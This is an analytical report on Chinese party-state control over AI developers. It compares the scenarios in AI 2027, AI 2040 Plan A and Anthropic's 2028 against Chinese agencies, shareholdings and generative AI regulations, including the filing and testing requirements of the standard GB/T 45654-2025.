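# Chinese party-state control over AI developers: what scenarios assume and what the record shows

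## Who governs AI development in China and what full control would require

A handful of mostly private companies build China's most advanced AI models. They operate under the party-state, meaning the Chinese Communist Party and the government organs it directs. The party-state decides which AI services may open to the public, pays for some of their infrastructure, and holds minority stakes in some developers through state funds and state-owned companies. People disagree about how much control that amounts to. In several scenarios of the future of AI, including the best known, *AI 2027*, Beijing pulls the country's developers into one national effort when its leaders choose to. In December 2026 the developers were still separate companies, competing for customers and raising their own money.

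### The agencies

China has no single AI agency. Matt Sheehan mapped the bureaucracy in detail in *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*, written after the Trump–Xi summit of May 2026. He warned that outsiders see little of its turf wars and that parts of the map are informed speculation. Some of the bodies on the map formally belong to the government and others to the Party, but the Party holds the real power in both cases because it has commissions above the ministries and committees inside them.

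The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) is the regulator and also serves as the office of a party commission. Xi Jinping once chaired that commission, and his chief of staff, Cai Qi, chairs it now. The CAC has written most of the binding rules on AI, and it runs the filing system that a public chatbot must pass through before launch. For most of the past five years, it focused on political content. Sheehan finds that the CAC and the bodies under it have more recently also turned to AI-enabled cyberattacks, the risks of AI agents and loss of human control.

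The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state planning body, has a broader and less clearly defined role. It became involved in AI through computing infrastructure, and it also reviews foreign investment. ChatGPT appeared after a long crackdown on Chinese technology companies. Alarmed by the gap with the United States, the leadership reconsidered how tightly to control these companies, and then apparently asked the NDRC to coordinate AI policy across the ministries. Nobody announced this role, and Sheehan could not establish how the coordination works or how well. But the NDRC has visibly been the second signatory on key regulations since mid-2023, and it leads the work on "AI+", the government's plan to spread AI through the economy.

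Other ministries have narrower roles. The Ministry of Science and Technology advises the leadership on where the science is going and funds large national projects. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) oversees industrial uses of AI, co-signs the CAC's rules and does much of the technical work behind them. The Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) administers controls on technology exports. The State-owned Assets Supervision and Administration Commission (SASAC) oversees enterprises owned by the central government, such as the telecoms operators China Mobile and China Telecom. None of the main AI developers is among them, so SASAC influences AI mostly through what those enterprises buy and invest in.

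Even a policy on AI in factories can involve many agencies. Eight bodies, including the CAC, NDRC, MOFCOM and SASAC, signed MIIT's *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative* (2026). The agencies also report to different leaders. The CAC serves Cai Qi's commission, and the science ministry serves one that Ding Xuexiang chairs. Ding's government portfolio also formally includes the NDRC, but Sheehan thinks the NDRC's tie to Vice Premier He Lifeng, who used to run it and whose protégé runs it now, probably matters more. An order to merge the developers would probably have to come from above all these agencies, and several of them would have to carry it out together.

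Provincial and city governments also influence AI development, and not always in the way Beijing would like. In DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), a collection of specialist comments on the Five-Year Plan that runs to 2030, Kendra Schaefer describes local officials racing to build data centres to meet targets, often with no regard for the local power grid or for demand. The central leadership is using the new plan to try to take back the decision about where capacity goes, which suggests that its control over this had been limited.

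### The developers

Seven companies come up again and again.

- DeepSeek, in Hangzhou, makes open models that rival American ones at low cost. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, supplied about 20 billion of the roughly 50 billion yuan in its first outside funding round, which according to Jiang (2026), in *How DeepSeek's landmark funding cements founder's grip amid heated AI rivalry*, would keep the company's direction in Liang's hands. Outside shareholders now include technology firms, state telecoms operators and a national AI fund.
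- Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud company, makes the Qwen models. Its shares trade in New York and Hong Kong.
- ByteDance, the owner of TikTok's Chinese sister app Douyin, makes the Doubao chatbot. It is a private company, and its founders, staff and outside investors, many of them foreign, own it.
- Tencent, which runs the messaging app WeChat, develops its own models and invests in other people's. It trades in Hong Kong, and a Dutch investment group, Prosus, has long been its largest shareholder.
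- Moonshot, the maker of Kimi, is a Beijing start-up that the former Tsinghua professor Yang Zhilin co-founded in 2023, as ChinaTechNews recounts in *China's Moonshot plans IPO in 6 months after AI breakthrough* (2026). Its founders and private investors own it. It took apart its overseas holding company after Chinese regulators issued new rules, reports Osawa, in *Moonshot AI Files Confidentially for Hong Kong IPO*.
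- Z.ai, known until recently as Zhipu, grew out of Tsinghua University and has traded in Hong Kong since January 2026. It had no single controlling shareholder in the run-up to its listing.
- MiniMax, known for models that need little computing power, also trades in Hong Kong.

State money is easiest to trace in Z.ai (also known as Zhipu) and DeepSeek. According to *Zhipu AI becomes first of China's 'AI Six' to pursue IPO* (Chang and Li, 2025), when Zhipu began preparing to list, its founders and their allies controlled about 37% of the votes, and its shareholders included Alibaba, Tencent, and investment vehicles backed by the Beijing and Hangzhou authorities. More Beijing state capital went in at the listing, the state broadcaster CGTN (2026) reported.

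Company records from November 2026 show that the investors in DeepSeek's second round hold 17.3% of the company through a single vehicle. China Mobile supplied around 7.7% of that round, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser*. If its share of the vehicle matches its contribution, China Mobile owns a little over 1% of DeepSeek. Ordinary shares in that amount would not give it control, but a holding that small can be a "golden share", which carries special rights such as a board seat. Shareholder lists are less likely to show those rights than the size of the holding.

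### Compute and open weights

Compute means the computing power used to train and run AI models. It can be measured in chips or in floating-point operations (FLOP), the single arithmetic steps a chip performs. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026) describes FLOP as a standard measure of computing work. If 10,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second, run for 100 days and spend 40% of their capacity on useful work, they perform about 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Twice as many chips would do the same work in half the time if they could work together as well as the smaller group. Much of the argument about pooling China's chips depends on whether larger groups of chips can do this.

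An open-weight model is one whose developer has published its weights, or parameters, which are the numeric values it learned in training. Anyone can then download, alter and run the model. Moonshot published the weights of its Kimi K3 model on 27 July 2026, as ChinaTechNews reports in *China's Moonshot AI passes funding goal to hit $45.2 billion valuation* (2026). Most leading Chinese models are open-weight. A government can stop a developer from publishing weights, and it can shut down a service at home afterwards, but it can't recall the copies that people abroad have already made.

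### Five abilities

"Control" is too broad to test as a single claim, so it helps to split it into five things a state might be able to do and ask what evidence would show whether it can do each one.

1. To know what developers are building. Officials have this ability if they learn of a large training run, and of what the resulting model can do, while the work is still going on and without waiting for the company's publicity. A working duty to report such runs would be good evidence. A leading model that took the regulators by surprise would be evidence against.

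2. To block a release. The clear case is a company with a finished model that holds it back, or withdraws it, because officials said no. If companies launch without permission and nothing happens to them, the ability is weak. This one is easy to underrate, since a company that expects a refusal may never apply, and then there is no refusal on record.

3. To allocate money, chips and people. Adding to what companies have, with a subsidy or an investment, is the mild form. Taking chips or engineers from one developer and giving them to another is much stronger, and evidence for the mild form doesn't establish it. There is also a middle case: Beijing limited imports of Nvidia's H200 chip even after Washington relaxed its own controls, as Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* (2026) notes. Officials can evidently keep chips from the whole industry. That leaves open whether they could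 move them between laboratories.

4. To direct research. The test is whether a laboratory drops work it wanted to do, or takes up work it didn't, on official instruction. Agreement between a government plan and a company's output proves little. Chinese developers work hard on efficiency, which suits the government, but a shortage of chips would push them that way in any case. Disagreement tells us more. Government policy leans towards putting AI to use in industry, while Liang reportedly told investors that DeepSeek cares only about making models more intelligent. That is one anonymous source's account of one meeting, so it should not carry much weight, but it is the right kind of evidence.

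5. To merge developers into one project. Here separate companies would put their staff, chips and research under one management and stop competing. A shared technical standard or a joint investment would fall well short. Rival model releases and separate fundraising are evidence that no merger has taken place, though not that one is impossible.

In practice, the state can have some of these abilities without the others. Suppose a laboratory trains a powerful model in the spring and uses it only in-house, to write code and run experiments. The CAC's tests apply to models intended for public release. If the company applies to launch the model in the autumn, the CAC can refuse, and the refusal will hold. But by then the regulator may have been unaware of the model for half a year, the period that matters most in scenarios where AI speeds up AI research.

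### Nationalization, centralization and state steering

Writers on the subject often use "nationalization" for anything from a subsidy to a takeover. Strictly, it means the state takes ownership of a company. Centralization means bringing separate developers' staff, chips and research under one state-directed project, whoever owns the companies. State steering means influencing private firms through rules, funding, purchasing and informal instructions without taking them over.

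State ownership and centralization can vary independently. The state owns both China Mobile and China Telecom, yet they compete for subscribers and appear as separate investors in DeepSeek. Beijing could in principle buy every developer in the country and leave them as separate as they are now. It could also order private companies to lend their best engineers and chips to a national laboratory while their shares continued to trade in Hong Kong. So a state investment in a developer does not by itself bring the merger in the scenarios any closer.

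Observers in 2026 mostly describe the party-state as steering AI developers. In the DigiChina collection, Johanna Costigan writes that officials cue companies through policies and slogans. Paul Triolo regards the five-year plans as high-level guidance that long ago stopped being plans in the old sense. Ben Murphy points out that the new plan promises leading enterprises more freedom to choose their technical routes and partners on state-funded projects, which is close to the opposite of centralization. The same plan does include a national network for sending computing jobs to underused data centres, which is a form of allocation. The leadership also might not keep to its lighter methods in an emergency. Angela Zhang, in the same collection, argues that China's hierarchical system can align laws, approvals and local experiments quickly once its leaders decide that a sector is strategic.

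### Why the answer matters

Scenario writers need to know how much control the party-state has over AI developers for two reasons, each involving different state powers. The first is that the power to allocate resources, direct developers and merge them could affect the pace of a race with the United States. If seven developers held equal shares of the country's chips, a merger could increase the size of the largest possible training run up to sevenfold without any new chips. The real gain would be smaller, because the shares aren't equal, many chips are busy serving customers, and different makes of chip work badly together. Still, if China could quickly merge its developers into one project, that project would threaten an American lead far more than seven rivals would.

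The other question is whether a pause or a treaty would hold. Beijing would need to know about large training runs and be able to stop them, but it would not need to merge developers. Stopping a run is harder than refusing a launch because the government has to act before there is a product. A government that lacked these abilities could sign an agreement in good faith and still fail to keep it. Sheehan expects each country's domestic measures to matter more than international agreements for now, which makes it more important that Chinese regulators can find out what domestic developers are doing.

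Six kinds of evidence bear on these questions, and each has limits. Legal texts set out what officials may demand, but not whether they demand it or whether companies obey. The public registry of AI models records which products passed through the system, so it omits models that companies never offered to the public. Tests of the models can reveal whether political rules have shaped their answers, but not who chose the developer's research programme. Case reports on firms provide the most direct evidence of the state using its power, though they tend to rest on unnamed sources, and dramatic cases get more coverage than quiet ones. Measurements of computing power can set a ceiling on what a merged project could achieve, whatever its leaders intend. History and expert judgement are the only evidence of how the party-state behaves when it is determined to get something, but the precedents come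 from other technologies, and the experts are working from the same incomplete record as everyone else.

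## What the scenarios say Beijing does

A scenario describes the future as a series of dated events. A careful one can show whether the chain of events is coherent, meaning that each step gives the people in the next one a motive and the means, and that the numbers add up. It can't show how likely a step is, because a good writer can make an improbable decision follow smoothly from the one before. This limit matters here because the best-known scenarios explain at some length why Beijing would want control over its AI developers, but mostly assume that it could have it.

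### The merger in AI 2027

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) traces a path from the unreliable AI agents of mid-2025 to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, by the end of 2027. Lead author Daniel Kokotajlo used to work at OpenAI and now heads the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Two invented companies lead the race, OpenBrain in the United States and DeepCent in China. Kokotajlo and his colleagues invented DeepCent because they thought DeepSeek, Tencent and Alibaba all had strong projects and didn't want to single one out.

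By mid-2026 in the story, China has about 12% of the world's AI-relevant compute, equivalent to 3 million Nvidia H100s, the standard AI chip of 2024. That is twice as much as a year earlier. According to the notes, smuggled chips account for 450,000 of the increase, Huawei's production for 800,000 and legal imports for 250,000. DeepCent is about six months behind OpenBrain, largely because it has too few chips.

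The General Secretary distrusts software companies and has so far preferred factories. Hawks in the Party warn him that the Party can no longer ignore the AI race, and he commits to it fully. The reorganization takes about a year. He immediately sets up a mechanism for companies to share ideas while they finish the jobs already running on their own machines. By the end of 2026 they share model weights and divide work between their data centres, so that one site might train a new model while another runs experiments. The best researchers join a single collective led by DeepCent. The state creates a Centralized Development Zone next to the Tianwan nuclear power plant, with a huge data centre for DeepCent and secure housing and offices to which the researchers will eventually move.

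The collective uses almost half of China's AI compute at this stage, and more than 80% of new chips go to the zone. Kokotajlo and colleagues explain in their notes why the shares aren't higher. Much of the remaining compute runs services such as social-media recommendations, or sits in small clusters too scattered to be useful. Companies had also already secured many large orders of new chips for other purposes, and they don't want to give everything to the national effort. Even so, the zone's share of new chips passes 90% by the end of the year. The zone has enough power for the largest single cluster in the world at least a year before it has enough chips to fill the building.

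Pooling chips doesn't make up for weaker algorithms, so the leadership also relies on espionage. In February 2027 Chinese intelligence steals the weights of Agent-2, a model OpenBrain has kept in-house, and DeepCent hurries to get it running and speed up its own research. The American president responds with cyberattacks on DeepCent, but they do little immediate damage because the zone's operators have cut its outside connections.

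By then the zone holds 40% of China's AI compute. If the national stock doubles from *N* chips to 2*N*, and 80% of the new *N* go to the zone, the zone has 0.8*N* out of 2*N*. The doubling is counted from early 2026 but the diversion only from the middle of the year, so 40% is probably a little high. Officials can reach that share by deciding who receives new chips, without taking any from existing data centres. Putting almost half of all existing compute to work for the collective by mid-2026 would require much more of them, since many of those chips would belong to DeepCent's competitors unless DeepCent already owned an enormous share.

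The zone eventually holds about 10% of the world's AI-relevant compute, roughly as much as one top American laboratory. This is hard to reconcile with the other numbers until late in the story. If China's share of the world total stays at 12% and the zone holds 40% of that, the zone has only about 5% of the world's compute. A chart in *AI 2027* shows the zone's share of Chinese compute rising to 70% by December 2027, which would give it a little over 8% of the world total.

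The scenario also acknowledges that a pool of Huawei chips, older Nvidia chips and smuggled ones would be awkward to use. Different makes need different software, and the training code becomes slower and fails more often. In the story, the stolen model does most of the engineering to fix this, and within about a month the Chinese project runs almost as efficiently as the American ones. This answer to one of the main technical objections to a merger depends on the earlier theft, so anyone who doubts the theft has reason to doubt the pooling too.

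### What the authors argue for and what they assume

Beijing's motive for centralizing compute is the best-supported part of what the scenarios say about China. If compute is scarce and AI progress depends on it, several companies running overlapping experiments waste a lot of it. A leader who had decided that AI was the decisive technology would then have an obvious reason to pool their chips.

AI 2027 says far less about how Beijing brings the companies under its control. The only sign of their reluctance is that some chips don't reach the zone at first. No founder refuses to cooperate, no foreign shareholder objects and no ministry tries to protect its authority. The scenario treats resistance more carefully in its American half. When someone in Washington suggests nationalizing OpenBrain, other officials think it premature, advisers from the technology industry warn that a takeover would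 ruin what makes the company valuable, and the president holds off. It isn't clear why nobody in Beijing makes the same argument.

Kokotajlo and colleagues call the change nationalization, but what they describe is centralization. The passage contains nothing about who owns the shares.

AI 2027 presents its scenario as one of many possible futures. It draws on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. At publication, the forecasters' single most likely year for artificial general intelligence (AGI) was 2027, but their median dates were somewhat later. The paper treats its forecast up to the end of 2026, which includes the General Secretary's decision, as much better grounded than the rest, citing trends in compute, algorithms and test scores. Those trends can be used to estimate how many chips China will have in a given summer, but not whether its leader will change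 his mind that summer or how far the companies will go along with him.

Five things have to happen for the story to come true as told. The leader has to decide, the companies have to share their secrets, the researchers have to move, the chips have to go where officials send them, and the pooled hardware has to work. If each step had an 80% chance, given that the earlier ones had happened, the chance of all five happening would be about 33% (0.8⁵). The 80% is invented for the example, and DeepCent could become formidable even if one or two steps failed. But added detail makes a story easier to picture and less likely to come true exactly as told, and estimating the real probability of any step requires evidence from outside the story.

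Much of the plot depends on the merger. Even with it, OpenBrain has twice DeepCent's compute in February 2027. If DeepCent had only a quarter of the pooled chips, the ratio would be eight to one, and China would find it much harder to stay within a few months of the lead. *An "Optimistic" 2027 Timeline*, a scenario posted on a forum, also has China pool its resources.

Some of the scenario's dates have now passed. China's developers were still separate in December 2026, but that doesn't refute the scenario, which has the merger complete only by about the middle of 2027. Companies could also be exchanging ideas under official pressure without outsiders noticing. Chip deliveries are a better test, because the scenario has more than 90% of new chips going to a single site by now, and Alibaba and ByteDance could hardly lose that much of their supply without their customers noticing.

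### A treaty that Beijing would have to enforce

The AI Futures Project's next scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, requires nearly the opposite of the Chinese state. Published in July 2026, it is a recommendation rather than a prediction. In it, the United States and China strike a deal that delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to the unofficial *A Short Summary of AI 2040*, the United States acts as well as it possibly could in the story, while China is supposed to act as it would in real life. The Chinese side of the story should therefore be believable as it stands.

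Scott Alexander, who helped write both scenarios, sets out the terms in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), though the views there are his own. China agrees because its leaders share American fears about losing control of AI, and because China is behind, so an enforced tie would suit them. The two governments then take joint control of the supply of new chips. Alexander thinks this part is easy because only a few companies design AI chips and only a few factories make them. Next, the governments trace existing chips through sales records and by looking for data centres too big to hide, and expect to find 98.5% of the chips. All of these go into licensed data centres that the other side's auditors can inspect.

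Training stops for a time. When it resumes, existing companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek still train models and sell them, but under a ceiling on capabilities that both countries raise at the same rate. According to Rodriguez and Cox's (2026) summary of a podcast interview with Kokotajlo, each country regulates its own companies while everyone else checks, and there is no single global regulator.

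Beijing therefore does not have to merge any companies, but it must do several things that are at least as hard. It must find nearly every AI chip in the country, including those in data centres that provincial officials built to meet their own targets. It must halt training runs that companies have already paid for. Under the plan's Total Research Transparency rule, it must make developers publish their algorithms and give outsiders access to their models. The plan also advises against releasing the weights of the most advanced models, so companies that now routinely publish their weights would have to stop doing so for those models. China's new data centres would be built in Canada and America's in Mongolia, where the rival could threaten to seize them if the deal collapsed.

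In Alexander's account, the Chinese state hides the missing 1.5% of chips and runs a secret military project on them. But a company could also hide chips from Beijing, and so could a city government that wanted to protect a local champion. With *AI 2027*'s figure of 3 million H100 equivalents in China, 1.5% would be 45,000 chips. Running for 100 days at 40% of capacity, they would perform about 1.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, roughly eight times that scenario's figure for training GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. By the plan's calculation, a covert project of this relative size would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage, so one cheating company wouldn't make the agreement fail by itself, though it might persuade Washington that Beijing was cheating.

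The paper puts the chance of a covert project succeeding at under 10% and concludes that Beijing wouldn't find one worth trying. A reader on the AI Futures Project's blog quotes the figure and objects that slowing America down could be a goal in itself. China might then sign an agreement, cheat on it and come out ahead even if the secret project failed.

Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that the AI 2040 plan treats disagreement in Beijing as a lack of information, as if Chinese leaders would agree once they understood the stakes. They might understand the stakes and still prefer weaker AI of their own to a stronger shared system that exposed their research and limited the Party's power. Friedman also sees a bargaining problem, because the terms that would attract China (access to American algorithms and time to catch up) are the ones Washington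 is least likely to accept.

Friedman's most useful point is that a state can be good at some tasks and bad at others. China is good at financing infrastructure, directing firms, allocating land and power, and mobilizing industry. It is much worse at independent auditing, truthful disclosure of anything linked to the military, and accepting limits on the Party that outsiders can trust. He thinks *Plan A* credits each country with the strengths of both. This seems right as a criticism of *Plan A*, but Friedman also concedes that China can direct firms, which is close to what *AI 2027* needs. He doesn't show that this holds for AI developers in particular. The state's record in steel or railways might not carry over to a laboratory whose main asset is a few hundred people who could resign.

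*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a forum critique, objects that the plan goes into great detail on making compute visible and almost none on how governments would decide which uses to permit. Regulators would need rules for stopping a training run even if they could see every one. In the comments, a participant who appears to have co-written the plan concedes that the case for China wanting a deal gets much weaker if China catches up, though America would then have more reason to want one. *Local Detours on A Narrow Path* makes a similar complaint about an earlier treaty proposal from the campaign group ControlAI, arguing that it rests on unrealistic assumptions about how one-party systems work.

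Kokotajlo and his colleagues don't claim that their plan is likely. Friedman reports their individual estimates as 3–15%, while Rodriguez and Cox report 5–20% for the plan "or something like it", a looser target that may explain some of the difference. Friedman also cites the project's own estimate that the agreement, once made, would have a 48% chance of collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years. To the criticism that the plan is unrealistic, Kokotajlo replies that it is worth recommending what would be good even to an audience that probably won't listen (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*). That is a fair defence of recommending the plan, but it doesn't show that Beijing could carry out its half, which Kokotajlo and his colleagues did mean to be realistic.

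### Anthropic's two futures and Jeffrey Ding's reply

Beijing does something drastic in both scenarios from the AI Futures Project, but rather little in Anthropic's *2028*. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models and competes with the Chinese laboratories, published the paper in May 2026 to argue for tighter export controls. In one of its two futures, Washington closes the loopholes in those controls, and American models are 12 to 24 months ahead by 2028. In the other, the loopholes stay open, and Chinese models are only a few months behind.

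In the second future, the Chinese laboratories catch up through smuggled chips, computing power rented abroad, weak enforcement of the rules on chipmaking equipment, looser American controls and distillation, which here means training on the outputs of American models queried through fake accounts. Companies could do nearly all of their part themselves. Beijing's main contribution comes afterwards, in a national push to get AI into the economy and the armed forces. Nobody in the scenario merges the laboratories or moves chips between them. Anthropic also cites press reports that Alibaba and ByteDance train their flagship models on American chips in South-East Asian data centres. Chips in another country would be difficult to add to a national pool.

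Yet Anthropic describes Chinese laboratories as under the Party's "jurisdiction and control", and the title of the second future refers to an ecosystem that the Party controls. The paper's one concrete claim about this control is that the Party would have had first access to a model like Mythos Preview if a Chinese laboratory had built one before an American laboratory did. Mythos Preview, which Anthropic made available to selected partners in April 2026, can find software vulnerabilities and combine them into attacks without human help. The paper doesn't explain how officials would learn of such a model and obtain it.

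Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, examined seven of the paper's assumptions in *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, published in his ChinAI newsletter. He sees some validity in the claim about first access, because Chinese rules on reporting software vulnerabilities might oblige a laboratory to share what such a model finds. But according to a study he quotes, the rules are ambiguous about who must report and how serious a flaw has to be, and MIIT, the industry ministry, might be unable to handle the volume of reports. If officials can't process the reports, they would learn much less than the legal text suggests.

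Most of Ding's reply concerns diffusion, the spread of a technology through an economy or an army. Anthropic expects a military to put new AI capabilities into the field within weeks. Ding's research on more than ten earlier general-purpose technologies suggests this takes much longer. Electricity changed armed forces over decades, mainly through communications, transport and logistics. Ding also thinks China is worse at diffusion than the United States. Although Alibaba runs a very large cloud business, Chinese companies have adopted cloud computing at half the American rate. He finds that China also lags in sharing technology and staff between civilian industry and the military.

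This is a fairly sceptical claim about state capacity. If Ding is right, strong companies and an official campaign aren't enough to get millions of other firms to change how they work. But the scenario in *AI 2027* doesn't depend on China's economy adopting AI quickly. DeepCent's researchers use the model inside a closed site to build a better one, which requires the cooperation of a few thousand people at most. A state that failed to get AI into ordinary businesses could still move the staff of seven companies. Ding doesn't discuss whether Beijing could do that, and Anthropic's paper gave him no reason to.

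Ding has less to say about AI that speeds up AI research, and a reader of ChinAI complained that he was too dismissive of it. He mentions an OpenAI experiment in which three engineers built a product without writing any code by hand. For a time they spent every Friday cleaning up poor AI output, and Ding expects similar adjustments to take far longer across a whole economy or army. His argument is plausible for an army but weaker for an AI laboratory, where the people making the adjustments also built the tools.

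### The scenarios against the five abilities

The table compares the three accounts by the powers a state might have over its developers. "States" means the story shows the power, "implies" means the story depends on it but doesn't show it, and "leaves out" means the story neither shows it nor depends on it.

| Ability | *AI 2027*, mid-2026 to early 2027 | AI Futures Project, *Plan A* | Anthropic, second future for 2028 |
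|---|---|---|---|
| Know what developers are building | Implies: companies share secrets with each other on the leader's orders | States: officials locate nearly all chips, and auditors see the research | Implies: the Party gets first access to a powerful model |
| Block a release | Leaves out | States: training pauses, then resumes under a ceiling | Leaves out |
| Allocate money, chips and people | States: over 80% of new chips go to one zone, and researchers will move there | States: chips go only to licensed sites | States a push for adoption, but leaves out moving chips between laboratories |
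| Direct research | Implies: the collective divides up the work | States: governments limit what companies may develop | Implies, through the word "control" |
| Merge developers | States: the best researchers join one collective | Leaves out: existing companies carry on | Leaves out |

Only *AI 2027* includes a merger of laboratories. Of the scenarios, it depends least on the state knowing beforehand what each laboratory has built, which is the ability *Plan A* needs most. A leader can order laboratories to work together without that knowledge, since the merger itself would reveal what they have. If Chinese regulators turn out to be slow to learn about models that companies keep in-house, that would be a modest problem for *AI 2027* and a serious one for *Plan A*.

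## What the law lets the state see and stop

China's binding rules on AI place few requirements on a developer while it is training a model, but once a chatbot opens to the public, officials can inspect the service, demand explanations and shut it down. This difference in legal power before and after launch matters most for a deal like *Plan A*.

According to Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026), China still had no unified national law on AI in November 2026. Most of the rules in force come from the CAC and other government departments and rank below the legislature's laws. Departments can write such rules quickly but have limited power to set fines.

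### From news feeds to chatbots

The first of these rules took effect on 1 March 2022. The CAC and three other agencies wrote it for the algorithms that choose what people see in news feeds, shopping apps and video apps. In the English text by Toner, Creemers and Webster, *Translation* (2022), the definition also includes "generative or synthetic" algorithms, so the rule could cover chatbots from the start.

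The rules introduced the algorithm filing, which applies to services with "public opinion properties" or "social mobilization capabilities" (roughly, those people could use to spread views or to organize). Within 10 working days of starting such a service, the provider must report its name, the type of algorithm, the field of use and a self-assessment. The CAC's national or local offices then have 30 working days to accept a complete file and issue a number. The online filing system opened on the day the rules took effect, according to China Justice Observer's *China Rolls Out Internet Information Service Algorithm Filing System* (2022).

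Formally this is a notification, since the company files after it has started providing the service. Officials can also inspect the algorithm, and the provider must give them technical help and data. A company that fails to file, or files false material, can be fined at most 100,000 yuan under these rules. DeepSeek's first outside funding round raised about 500,000 times that amount. Having to suspend updates to the service would hurt a company far more than the fine.

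The second set of rules covers "deep synthesis", meaning software that generates or alters text, images, sound or video. The Chinese central government's *Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis Internet Information Services* (2022) date from 25 November 2022, five days before ChatGPT was released, and took effect in January 2023. The definition includes question-and-answer dialogue as well as deepfakes, which were an obvious target.

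These provisions extended filing to "technical supporters", the companies that supply the technology behind someone else's service, so a laboratory that sells its model to an app maker must file too. The provisions also required app stores to check whether a service has its security assessment and filing, and to refuse or remove it if it breaks the rules. This makes the rules easier to enforce, because a few large stores can keep an unfiled app off most phones. If officials find a serious security risk, they can tell the provider to stop registering users or to suspend related services.

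### The Interim Measures, before and after

The third set is the most important for AI developers. The Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) apply to services that generate text, images, audio, video or other content for the public in mainland China. The CAC had published a much stricter draft, the *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), three months earlier. The table compares the main articles.

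| Subject | Draft, 11 April 2023 | Final text, 10 July 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Art. 2: research, development and use of generative AI products, as well as public services | Art. 2: public services only, with an exemption for research, development and use that doesn't reach the public |
| Content | Art. 4: output must reflect core socialist values and be true and accurate | Art. 4: the values and most of the bans remain, but providers need only take effective measures to improve accuracy |
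| Training data | Art. 7: providers must be able to ensure that data are true, accurate, objective and diverse | Art. 7: data must have lawful sources, and providers must take effective measures to improve their quality |
| Security assessment and filing | Art. 6: for every public service, with the assessment going to the CAC before launch | Art. 17: only for services that could affect public opinion or mobilize people, following other state rules |
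| Correcting bad output | Art. 15: filter it, and prevent a repeat within three months by retraining or similar methods | Art. 14: stop it, retrain or otherwise correct the model, and report to officials, with no fixed deadline for the retraining |
| Inspection | Art. 17: providers must supply information on data, labelling and the underlying algorithms when officials require it | Art. 19: providers must explain much the same things during inspections and give technical help, while officials must protect trade secrets |
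| Penalties | Art. 20: existing laws apply; otherwise warnings, then suspension or termination and a fine of up to 100,000 yuan | Art. 21: existing laws apply; otherwise warnings, then suspension of the service, with no fine of its own |

Some of the changes made the rules easier to obey. The draft required developers to ensure that a language model's answers were all true and its training text was all accurate, which no developer could guarantee. The final version requires only that they make an effort to do so. The political bans in Article 4, on content such as incitement to subvert the state or to separatism, barely changed.

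The change in scope matters more here. The draft rules would have applied to a laboratory that was only building a model, but the CAC then took out research and development and wrote an explicit exemption. The Chinese law firm Han Kun (2023) describes the result as excluding research and internal applications. Because the regulators removed coverage they had already drafted, the exemption is unlikely to be an oversight.

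The change may have come about because more agencies had joined in. The Library of Congress' *China* (2023) records that six other regulators signed the final version with the CAC, including the NDRC and the science and industry ministries. These agencies have an interest in the technology succeeding. The leadership was also worried about the gap with the United States. Both probably contributed, though the text doesn't explain the change.

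The final version also added Article 6, which promotes the technology by encouraging shared computing resources and public platforms for training data. This touches on how chips are allocated, but only as encouragement. Nothing in the Interim Measures lets an official take chips from one company and give them to another, choose a laboratory's research projects or combine two laboratories.

### One chatbot from training to launch

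A start-up in Hangzhou that wants to offer a free chatbot to the public starts its paperwork with the training data, long before it has a product. The benchmark is the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard usually known by its number, GB/T 45654-2025. It took effect on 1 November 2025 and replaced TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), a technical document from the national committee for cybersecurity standards. The "T" marks a recommended standard, so a company doesn't break the law merely by departing from it. But the standard exists partly to support filing, so a start-up that wants its filing accepted has a strong reason to follow it.

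Before collecting text from a website or data supplier, the start-up samples it. If more than 5% of the sample is illegal or "unhealthy", the start-up cannot use the source. It samples again after collection, then filters everything that remains. It also records where its data came from and tests people before letting them label data.

During training, the company has to treat the safety of the model's answers as one of the main measures of quality. It also checks regularly for backdoors, hidden flaws that would let an attacker control the model's behaviour. It draws up a list of at least 10,000 sensitive keywords, to be updated weekly, and a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, to be updated monthly. Two more banks, each with at least 500 questions, cover what the chatbot should refuse to answer and what it should not.

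Then it runs the tests. The standard gives these minimum samples and pass marks:

| Check | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, by hand | 4,000 items for each type of data, such as text or images | 96% acceptable |
| Training data, by software | 10% of each type of data | 98% acceptable |
| Chatbot's answers, by hand | 1,000 questions | 90% acceptable |
| Chatbot's answers, by software | 1,000 questions | 90% acceptable |
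| Questions it should refuse | 300 questions | Refuses at least 95% |
| Questions it should answer | 300 questions | Refuses no more than 5% |

An acceptable answer contains none of 31 listed risks. Eight fall under socialist core values, including subversion, separatism, terrorism, pornography and harmful falsehoods. Nine concern discrimination, five concern commercial wrongs such as breach of copyright, and seven concern harm to other people's rights. The last two are inaccuracy and unhelpfulness in sensitive services such as medical advice.

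The questions target the listed risks, so a 90% pass mark doesn't mean that one ordinary answer in ten may break the rules. The sample is also large enough to separate a fairly good model from a fairly bad one. If the questions are a random sample, a model that gives unacceptable answers to 8% of such questions would pass a test of 1,000 about 99 times out of 100, while a model that does so for 12% would pass about 3 times out of 100.

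The start-up can't pass by making its chatbot refuse all political questions. The questions the chatbot should answer have to cover China's political system, beliefs, history, ethnic groups and heroic martyrs, among other subjects. The company therefore has to spend time teaching the model acceptable answers. This is a small case of the state directing a developer's technical work, though it falls far short of choosing what the laboratory tries to invent.

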